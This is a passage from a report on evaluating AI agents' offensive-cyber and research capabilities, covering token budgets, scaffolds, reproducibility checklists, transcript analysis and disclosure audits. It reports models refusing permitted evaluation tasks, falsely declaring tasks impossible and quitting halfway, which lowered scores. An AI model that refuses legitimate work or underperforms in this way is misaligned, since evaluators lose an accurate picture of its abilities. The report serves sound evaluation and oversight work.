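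### When extra budget stops helping

A large token budget helps only if the scaffold can use it. Inspect's ReAct agent would gain little from a limit of 50 million tokens without compaction, and AISI's large gains came with compaction turned on. Agents also leave budget unused when they stop early, as Codex did on the university network. Evaluators can fix both problems in a general framework without writing a specialised hacking agent, and they should do so before concluding that a lack of specialised design held the model back.

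*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that ten leading models did substantially worse in a unified general framework than in tests designed for one domain, and that longer runs soon stopped helping. Running several attempts in parallel helped only a little, because the agents had trouble recognising which attempt was correct. The study left out methods that compress the history, which may partly explain why it found less benefit from larger budgets than AISI did. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that every general agent will succeed more often with more tokens.

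Very long runs can also be an inefficient use of money. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four agent systems between 100,000 and 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess. Quality kept rising, but more slowly at large budgets.

The study compared the agents' gains from larger token budgets with the gains from making many independent attempts and keeping the best. If ten attempts compete against one of equal quality, the odds are 10 to 1 that the best of the eleven is among the ten. Those odds correspond to 400 Elo points, so every tenfold increase in attempts adds 400 points. At the largest budgets, all four agent systems gained less than that from a tenfold increase in tokens.

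An evaluator with 100 million tokens might therefore do better with several medium-length runs than with one very long one, though the right split depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench, McFadyen and colleagues found that ten shorter attempts solved 72.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 65.7 per cent for one long attempt with the same total budget. Newer models gained less from splitting. Each attempt also had to be long enough to finish the task, so ten runs of 3 million tokens would not have completed AISI's network attack.

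Larger budgets also appear to help attackers more reliably than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose with both money and tokens, but larger budgets improved results little on a defensive test in which agents investigate an attack from its records. Claude Opus 4.8 scored best on that test with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. This fits AISI's explanation that budget matters most when an agent can check its own work.

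### A scaffold without a budget

A regulator that names a scaffold but no budget has specified very little about the evaluation. *CT0* (2026) argues that a Cybench score without a stated budget measures the budget as much as the model.

The same paper notes that OpenAI counts a Cybench task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and the paper accepts this as a legitimate upper bound for judging risk. This rule is a much better basis than a single attempt for claiming that a model can't do a task. But readers can't compare OpenAI's score with anyone else's unless they also know how many tokens and turns each attempt allowed.

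In AI research, the budget also includes time. GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 8.7 per cent of MLE-bench competitions in 24 hours and 11.8 per cent in 100 hours. With six attempts it reached 17.0 per cent, about the same as the stronger o1-preview with one attempt. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that its agent had earned medals in 35 of the 75 competitions after four hours and in 54 by the end. These figures count a competition if any of three runs won a medal, and they do not adjust for computing costs, but a regulator that stopped the test after four hours would clearly have underestimated the agent.

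Scoring an agent on the best of several attempts needs more care in AI research than in hacking, because an intruder usually knows when an attack has worked, while a researcher choosing among ten trained models can only estimate which will do best on new data. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* therefore reports the score of the submission the agent would have chosen separately from the score of the one that later proved best on the hidden answers. Using only the second score would credit the agent with knowledge it did not have.

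The specification should also include the rules on submissions. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly, success rose by 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 10.4 points on Terminal-Bench. In some of these runs, models received feedback on whether each answer was right, but most of the gain remained without it.

A regulator could set the token budget based on how long the task would take a skilled person. AISI found that the minimum number of tokens an agent needs grows in proportion to that time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. An hour's work takes millions of tokens. If it takes 2 million, a 20-hour task would need between 16 million (2 × 20^0.7) and 40 million, which is consistent with the 30 million that AISI's network attack required. These minimums come from the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, so a fair test would need a larger budget. The relationship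 also varies a lot between tasks.

Evaluators can also choose a budget by cost per success. AISI and Irregular suggest dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes, and repeating the calculation at several budgets. The cost per success is high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as more runs finish, then rises again once the extra tokens go mainly to runs that will fail anyway. An economical attacker would stop at the budget where the cost per success is lowest. That budget is too low for testing a claim that a model could not help a state attacker, which may be willing to pay ten times as much for one success.

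A small budget can also hide differences in design between scaffolds. ARTEMIS gained almost nothing on short exercises, where planning and memory matter less. A floor test with the 2.5 million tokens that AISI uses for tracking progress might therefore pass a scaffold that fails over ten hours. To learn whether a developer's harness can support a long intrusion, evaluators have to run it and the reference scaffold on at least a few long tasks, even if so few tasks give a statistically weak result.

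### How quickly public code catches up

The MLE-bench leaderboard gives some idea of how long closed systems stay ahead of open ones. Between July 2025 and early January 2026, ten closed systems without known leakage each scored higher than every earlier open system. An open system without known leakage matched or beat each of them within three months. The longest lead, InternAgent's, lasted 86 days.

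New models account for part of this speed. InternAgent used DeepSeek-R1, while the open system that overtook it used the newer Gemini 3 Pro. PiEvolve and MLEvolve are a better comparison because they used nearly the same model, and there the open system caught up after 40 days. The leaderboard also attracts people who want to publish, so three months would be an optimistic guess for how long open systems would take to match a scaffold that a criminal group keeps secret.

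These dates show how fast open specialised systems catch up with closed ones, not how long a general framework takes to absorb a specialised advance. The MLE-bench results suggest only a loose upper limit on that second lag, of about two years. A specialised scaffold clearly beat OpenHands in October 2024, and by October 2026 Claude Code matched a specialised scaffold on the easier tasks. Stronger models may have done as much as better scaffolds to close the gap.

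Specialized frameworks also borrow from general-purpose ones. ARTEMIS took its task list, notes and summaries from existing coding agents, then added the supervisor's tailored instructions and a check on results. Much of what helped it through a long operation was therefore already available in general-purpose software, although Codex used its time poorly.

An attacker can use a public specialised tool without waiting for OpenHands or Inspect to copy it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Claude Code can write and run scripts on demand, and that installing it is becoming less of an obstacle because chatbots can explain how. Someone who has installed Claude Code could then ask it to install ARTEMIS. For cyber claims, a sensible public reference would therefore include at least one general framework and the best published security scaffold, both with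 a budget large enough for the longest task in the claim.

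## What an outside reviewer can reproduce and check

A reviewer needs to know more than the framework and budget to repeat a developer's test, because many other choices also affect the score. The table lists what has to match before a rerun can confirm or contradict the original result.

| What must match | Does the framework's name settle it? | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Framework version | No | Release number or exact code, plus any local changes |
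| Prompts | Partly (the defaults, once the version is known) | Full text of the system and task prompts |
| Tools | Partly (Inspect's ReAct agent comes with only a submit tool) | List of tools, with their time and output limits |
| Budget | No | Limit on tokens, turns or time |
| Number of attempts | No | Runs per task, answers allowed per run, and the rule for combining runs |
| Model settings | No | Exact model, provider, reasoning level, temperature and safeguards |
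| Task environment | No | Installed software, internet access and any repairs to the tasks |
| Scorer | No | Scoring code, and the instructions for any model that acts as judge |

When an evaluation uses a public framework, an outside reviewer can check much of the setup from the commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the source code. The hash fixes the agent loop, the default prompts and the built-in tools, and the reviewer can download that version and read it. The hash of a private scaffold doesn't help a reviewer outside the company, who can't access the code.

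NAAIMES asks evaluators to record the hash together with the model version, the provider and every setting. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or store its weights at different precisions. Some models also change while keeping the same name. Starace could pin the Anthropic and OpenAI models to exact versions, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was available only as a preview, so a later rerun might test a different model.

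Even the prompt can be hard to reconstruct. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's instructions come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider, and that these can conflict. In one case, a scaffold's prompt conflicted with an instruction to abstain, which lowered accuracy.

### Reruns that went wrong

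Starace's experiment used a public framework and a public benchmark, but the installed version of the framework, Inspect, could not combine Google's search tool with the agent's other tools. Starace patched it. A reviewer using the same version without the patch could not have repeated the Gemini runs.

Default settings caused another difference. Starace's published plan called for reasoning to be on, but Starace knowingly left the setting blank for the runs, and Inspect treats a blank setting as off. A reviewer could easily do the same by accident. In 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level, some runs also never finished.

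A benchmark's own scaffold can be faulty too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested an agent from the official code of TAU-bench, which simulates customer service. The agent's prompt included worked examples taken from the test. Anyone could have read that code, but the leaderboard's team found the leak only by analysing logs after the runs. They then dropped the agent from their analysis.

Scorers sometimes reject right answers. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16 per cent. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the scorer accepted too narrow a range of results and understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17 per cent. In their own study of TAU-bench's airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had understated by nearly 50 per cent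 how often agents succeeded in all five attempts.

An exact rerun would repeat all of these mistakes, so a reviewer has to check the parts of the harness as well as the total score.

### A worked example: the report on o1

In December 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) reported on their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1. They describe the agent as a simple ReAct loop and explain each step. The next table compares their account of the cyber tests with the list above.

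| Item | What the institutes disclose | What a reviewer would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Framework version | The US tests used agents based on Inspect | The version number |
| Prompts | One example of a UK task prompt | The system prompts and the changes made for o1 |
| Tools | Command line, Python, file tools, a decompiler and a submit tool | The code for the tools |
| Budget | 100 messages per attempt in the US tests | Any limit for the UK tests |
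| Number of attempts | Ten per task | The number of answers allowed per attempt in the UK tests |
| Model settings | Temperature 1, which did best in simple trials | The reasoning setting, and access to the version tested |
| Task environment | Kali Linux, a system with security tools installed | The 32 private UK tasks, and a list of the repairs to the US tasks |
| Scorer | A task counts as solved if the agent submits the flag | Results for each UK task |

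The US institute tested o1 on Cybench's 40 public hacking exercises. It moved them into Inspect and fixed bugs in some, so a reviewer who downloads the original benchmark will not get quite the same test. o1 solved 45 per cent of the exercises at least once in ten attempts, and succeeded in 34.5 per cent of all attempts.

The institute gives a standard error of about 7 points for the second figure, but most of that reflects uncertainty about how o1 would do on other exercises of the same kind. A rerun uses the same exercises, so its result should be much closer to the original. On nearly every exercise, o1 succeeded in either all of its attempts or none. By a rough calculation from the results for each exercise, chance differences between runs would add a standard error of only about 1 point. If a reviewer repeated all 400 attempts and got 28 per cent, the set-up or the model would almost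 certainly have changed.

The report also shows how success rose with the number of messages. o1 was still solving more exercises when the other models had begun to level off. A reader can therefore see that the 100-message limit probably kept o1 from solving more, which the headline score alone would not show.

The UK results are harder to check, and one of them is inconsistent. The summary gives o1 a score of 46 per cent on "cybersecurity apprentice" exercises, but the results section gives 36 per cent for what it describes as 13 tasks. Six successes out of 13 is 46 per cent, but no whole number of successes gives 36. The same 36 per cent appears a few lines later as o1's score on apprentice-level tasks in finding vulnerabilities, so somebody may have copied it into the wrong place. Results for each task, which the US institute printed for Cybench, would have shown which figure is correct.

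Another result suggests a fault in the test. On tasks where some of the agent's tools were deliberately broken, o1 succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts, compared with 73 per cent for the older o1-preview. The institutes say that the early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and that they adapted their agents to compensate. Some of these problems may have remained and lowered the score. A reviewer would have to read the transcripts to find out.

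### What transcripts add

A transcript records the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. In 2025, UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 private hacking tasks. All the models ran in a ReAct agent with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The newest model from each of two unnamed developers solved 55 per cent of the tasks at least once.

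The transcripts revealed faults that could not be seen in these pass rates. One model refused to engage in about 30 per cent of its attempts. It typically entered its apology in the answer-submission tool, which it used some 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scorer recorded wrong answers, so the refusals appeared in the results as failures to solve the task.

How much this distorted the score depends on how the refusals were spread across tasks. If they were random, the model would almost never have refused all ten attempts at the same task (the chance is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million). If it refused the same tasks every time, about 21 of the 71 tasks went untested. In a sample of ten tasks that no model had solved, this model barely used the command line or Python on seven, which suggests that its refusals were concentrated on particular tasks. UK AISI concluded that it could not tell whether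 the model could solve the tasks it had not attempted.

Other models gave up less openly. They declared a task impossible, asked for more information or wrote instructions for a nonexistent user. Three models made such statements in 20 to 60 per cent of their messages on unsolved tasks. The scaffold prompted models to continue whenever they failed to call a tool, but these three still called tools in fewer than 75 per cent of their messages.

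The transcripts also showed that one developer's reasoning models had hardly used their reasoning mode, although UK AISI had set it to "high". A reviewer with only the list of settings would have believed the models were reasoning at length.

In its study, UK AISI ran its more detailed scans on only a small part of the transcripts and assumed the scanning model's labels were accurate. It also couldn't tell which faults a different prompt or scaffold would have fixed. A transcript can show that a fault made a run fail, but someone has to repair the fault and rerun the task to learn whether the model would have succeeded. If the scaffold is public, an outside reviewer can at least try this.

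Searching transcripts for obvious phrases misses many refusals. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scored unexpectedly low on Cybench. In some transcripts, the agent called a necessary step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few cases but missed the rest because models refused in too many different ways. Language models can search by meaning instead, but people have to check a sample of their labels.

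Reviewers can also learn a lot from a fairly small sample of transcripts. If a fault spoils 5 per cent of the failed runs, a random sample of 59 failed transcripts has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected run (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). If it spoils 1 per cent, the reviewer would need 299 transcripts for the same chance. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding runs that look suspicious, such as those that hit a limit or failed an easy task when the model had solved harder ones.

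### Checking how the developer searched

A reviewer can also judge how thoroughly the developer looked for the model's best performance, whichever scaffold the developer used. In July 2025, UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* described a checklist for the institute's own researchers. They establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures, and work through prompting techniques that might help, while taking care to keep test data out of the tuning.

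The researchers report both failed and successful attempts to improve the score. The failures are more useful for assessing a claim that a model lacks a capability. If a developer lists 15 changes that made no difference, a reader has some reason to think the model is near its limit, and an expert can point out any obvious change missing from the list. A public framework would be a good baseline for this record because readers could see how much the developer's own work added.

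NAAIMES suggests separating the data by exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the total and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. These percentages are only a rule of thumb, and they suit large question sets better than hacking suites. With Cybench's 40 exercises, only 8 to 12 would remain for the final test. If a model failed all 12, its true success rate on similar exercises could still be as high as 22 per cent (the rate at which 12 straight failures would happen 5 per cent of the time).

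A developer claiming that a model lacks a capability could reasonably also report results on the tasks its engineers used for tuning. Tuning may inflate the score, but if the model still fails those tasks, that is stronger evidence of inability than failure on tasks the engineers have never seen.

Other standards cover what the developer publishes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report should identify the exact model, the safeguards that were active, the elicitation techniques and the number of runs. It should also state what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. That last requirement is especially useful for inability claims, because it stops a developer from deciding after the test how low a score has to be to support the claim.

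STREAM's summary checklist does not mention a scaffold version or a token budget. Both would have to fall under its request for "sufficient detail" about elicitation, so a regulator could usefully add them by name. STREAM also says that it rates the reporting and not the test itself. A developer could earn full marks for honestly describing weak elicitation, although readers could still see that it was weak.

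*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to three developers' reports written before the standard existed, which shows that outsiders can use such a checklist before companies adopt it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a broader draft of voluntary guidance in January 2026, covering how to choose, run and report benchmark tests of models and agents.

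### How much published tests disclose

Evaluators rarely disclose this much unless required to. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They obtained the full text of 4,766 and used a language model to extract the settings. Of the 3,052 papers for which they could determine which settings applied, only 36 (1.2 per cent) disclosed them all.

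Most papers described their prompting strategy (72 per cent), but only 21 per cent of those testing a reasoning model said whether reasoning was on, and 5.6 per cent of those testing a model that could use tools said whether it had access to them. The share of papers reporting every applicable setting rose from 0.6 per cent in 2023 to 3 per cent in 2026. Medicine has several reporting standards for AI studies, yet only 1.3 per cent of its papers reported every applicable setting.

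The papers also tended to test old models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, Gringras and Salahshoor found that the median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best model available at the time of the test. This lag is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because fewer than a fifth of the full-text papers gave the date of their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead lowers the median gap to 3.8 points. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.5 points. All of these estimates put the typical paper behind the frontier, but the headline figure may be about three times too large.

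The audited papers are academic work on applied tasks, and developers' reports on dangerous capabilities may well disclose more. But the audit is a reason not to use the research literature to support an inability claim, because a paper reporting that "AI" cannot do something may have tested an already outdated model in a set-up that nobody can reconstruct. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for authors and want journals and funders to enforce it.

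### Private tasks and unreleased models

Some critics will object that none of this helps with the tests that matter most. Developers keep dangerous tasks private to keep the answers out of training data and away from attackers. They also test models before release, often with the safeguards removed, and never give outsiders access to those versions. A reviewer who has the exact code of OpenHands but neither the tasks nor the model can't rerun the tests. McCaslin and colleagues accept that even a very detailed report may not allow replication when the model, scaffold or test is private.

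An assessor working inside the company can get around much of this. The assessor would install a named version of a public framework on the company's systems, run it with the unreleased model on the private tasks, and compare the results with those from the company's own harness. The model and tasks would stay on the company's systems. Because the framework is public, outsiders could still inspect its code, and the assessor could use the same code at another company.

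STREAM already allows for part of this arrangement. When details are too sensitive to publish, it recommends that the developer give them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in its report. For a scaffold comparison, the statement could be short, listing the framework, version, budget, both scores, and the number of dangerous tasks that only the public framework solved.

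If an assessor ran the reference on both public and private tasks and published the settings, outsiders could repeat the public part once the model was released. In the o1 report, 55 of the 87 cyber tasks were public. A lower score would be hard to interpret, because the released model's safeguards might have caused it. A clearly higher score would suggest that the assessor's set-up had limited the model's performance, and would cast doubt on the private results too.

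The assessor also needs enough time. US AISI and UK AISI had access to o1 for a limited period and tried only one type of agent. UK AISI said that it could not assess the upper limit of the model's abilities. A familiar public framework saves some work, but o1's trouble with tool calls shows that a new model can break an agent that worked well with earlier ones. An assessor with only a few days may spend most of them fixing the agent.

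Outsiders also have to trust the assessor, who depends on the company for access and may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses it. The company could agree before testing that the assessor may publish the comparison whatever the result, with only the dangerous details removed. The assessor should also be able to read the transcripts from both the company's scaffold and the public one, since their scores could match just because the model refused the same tasks in both.
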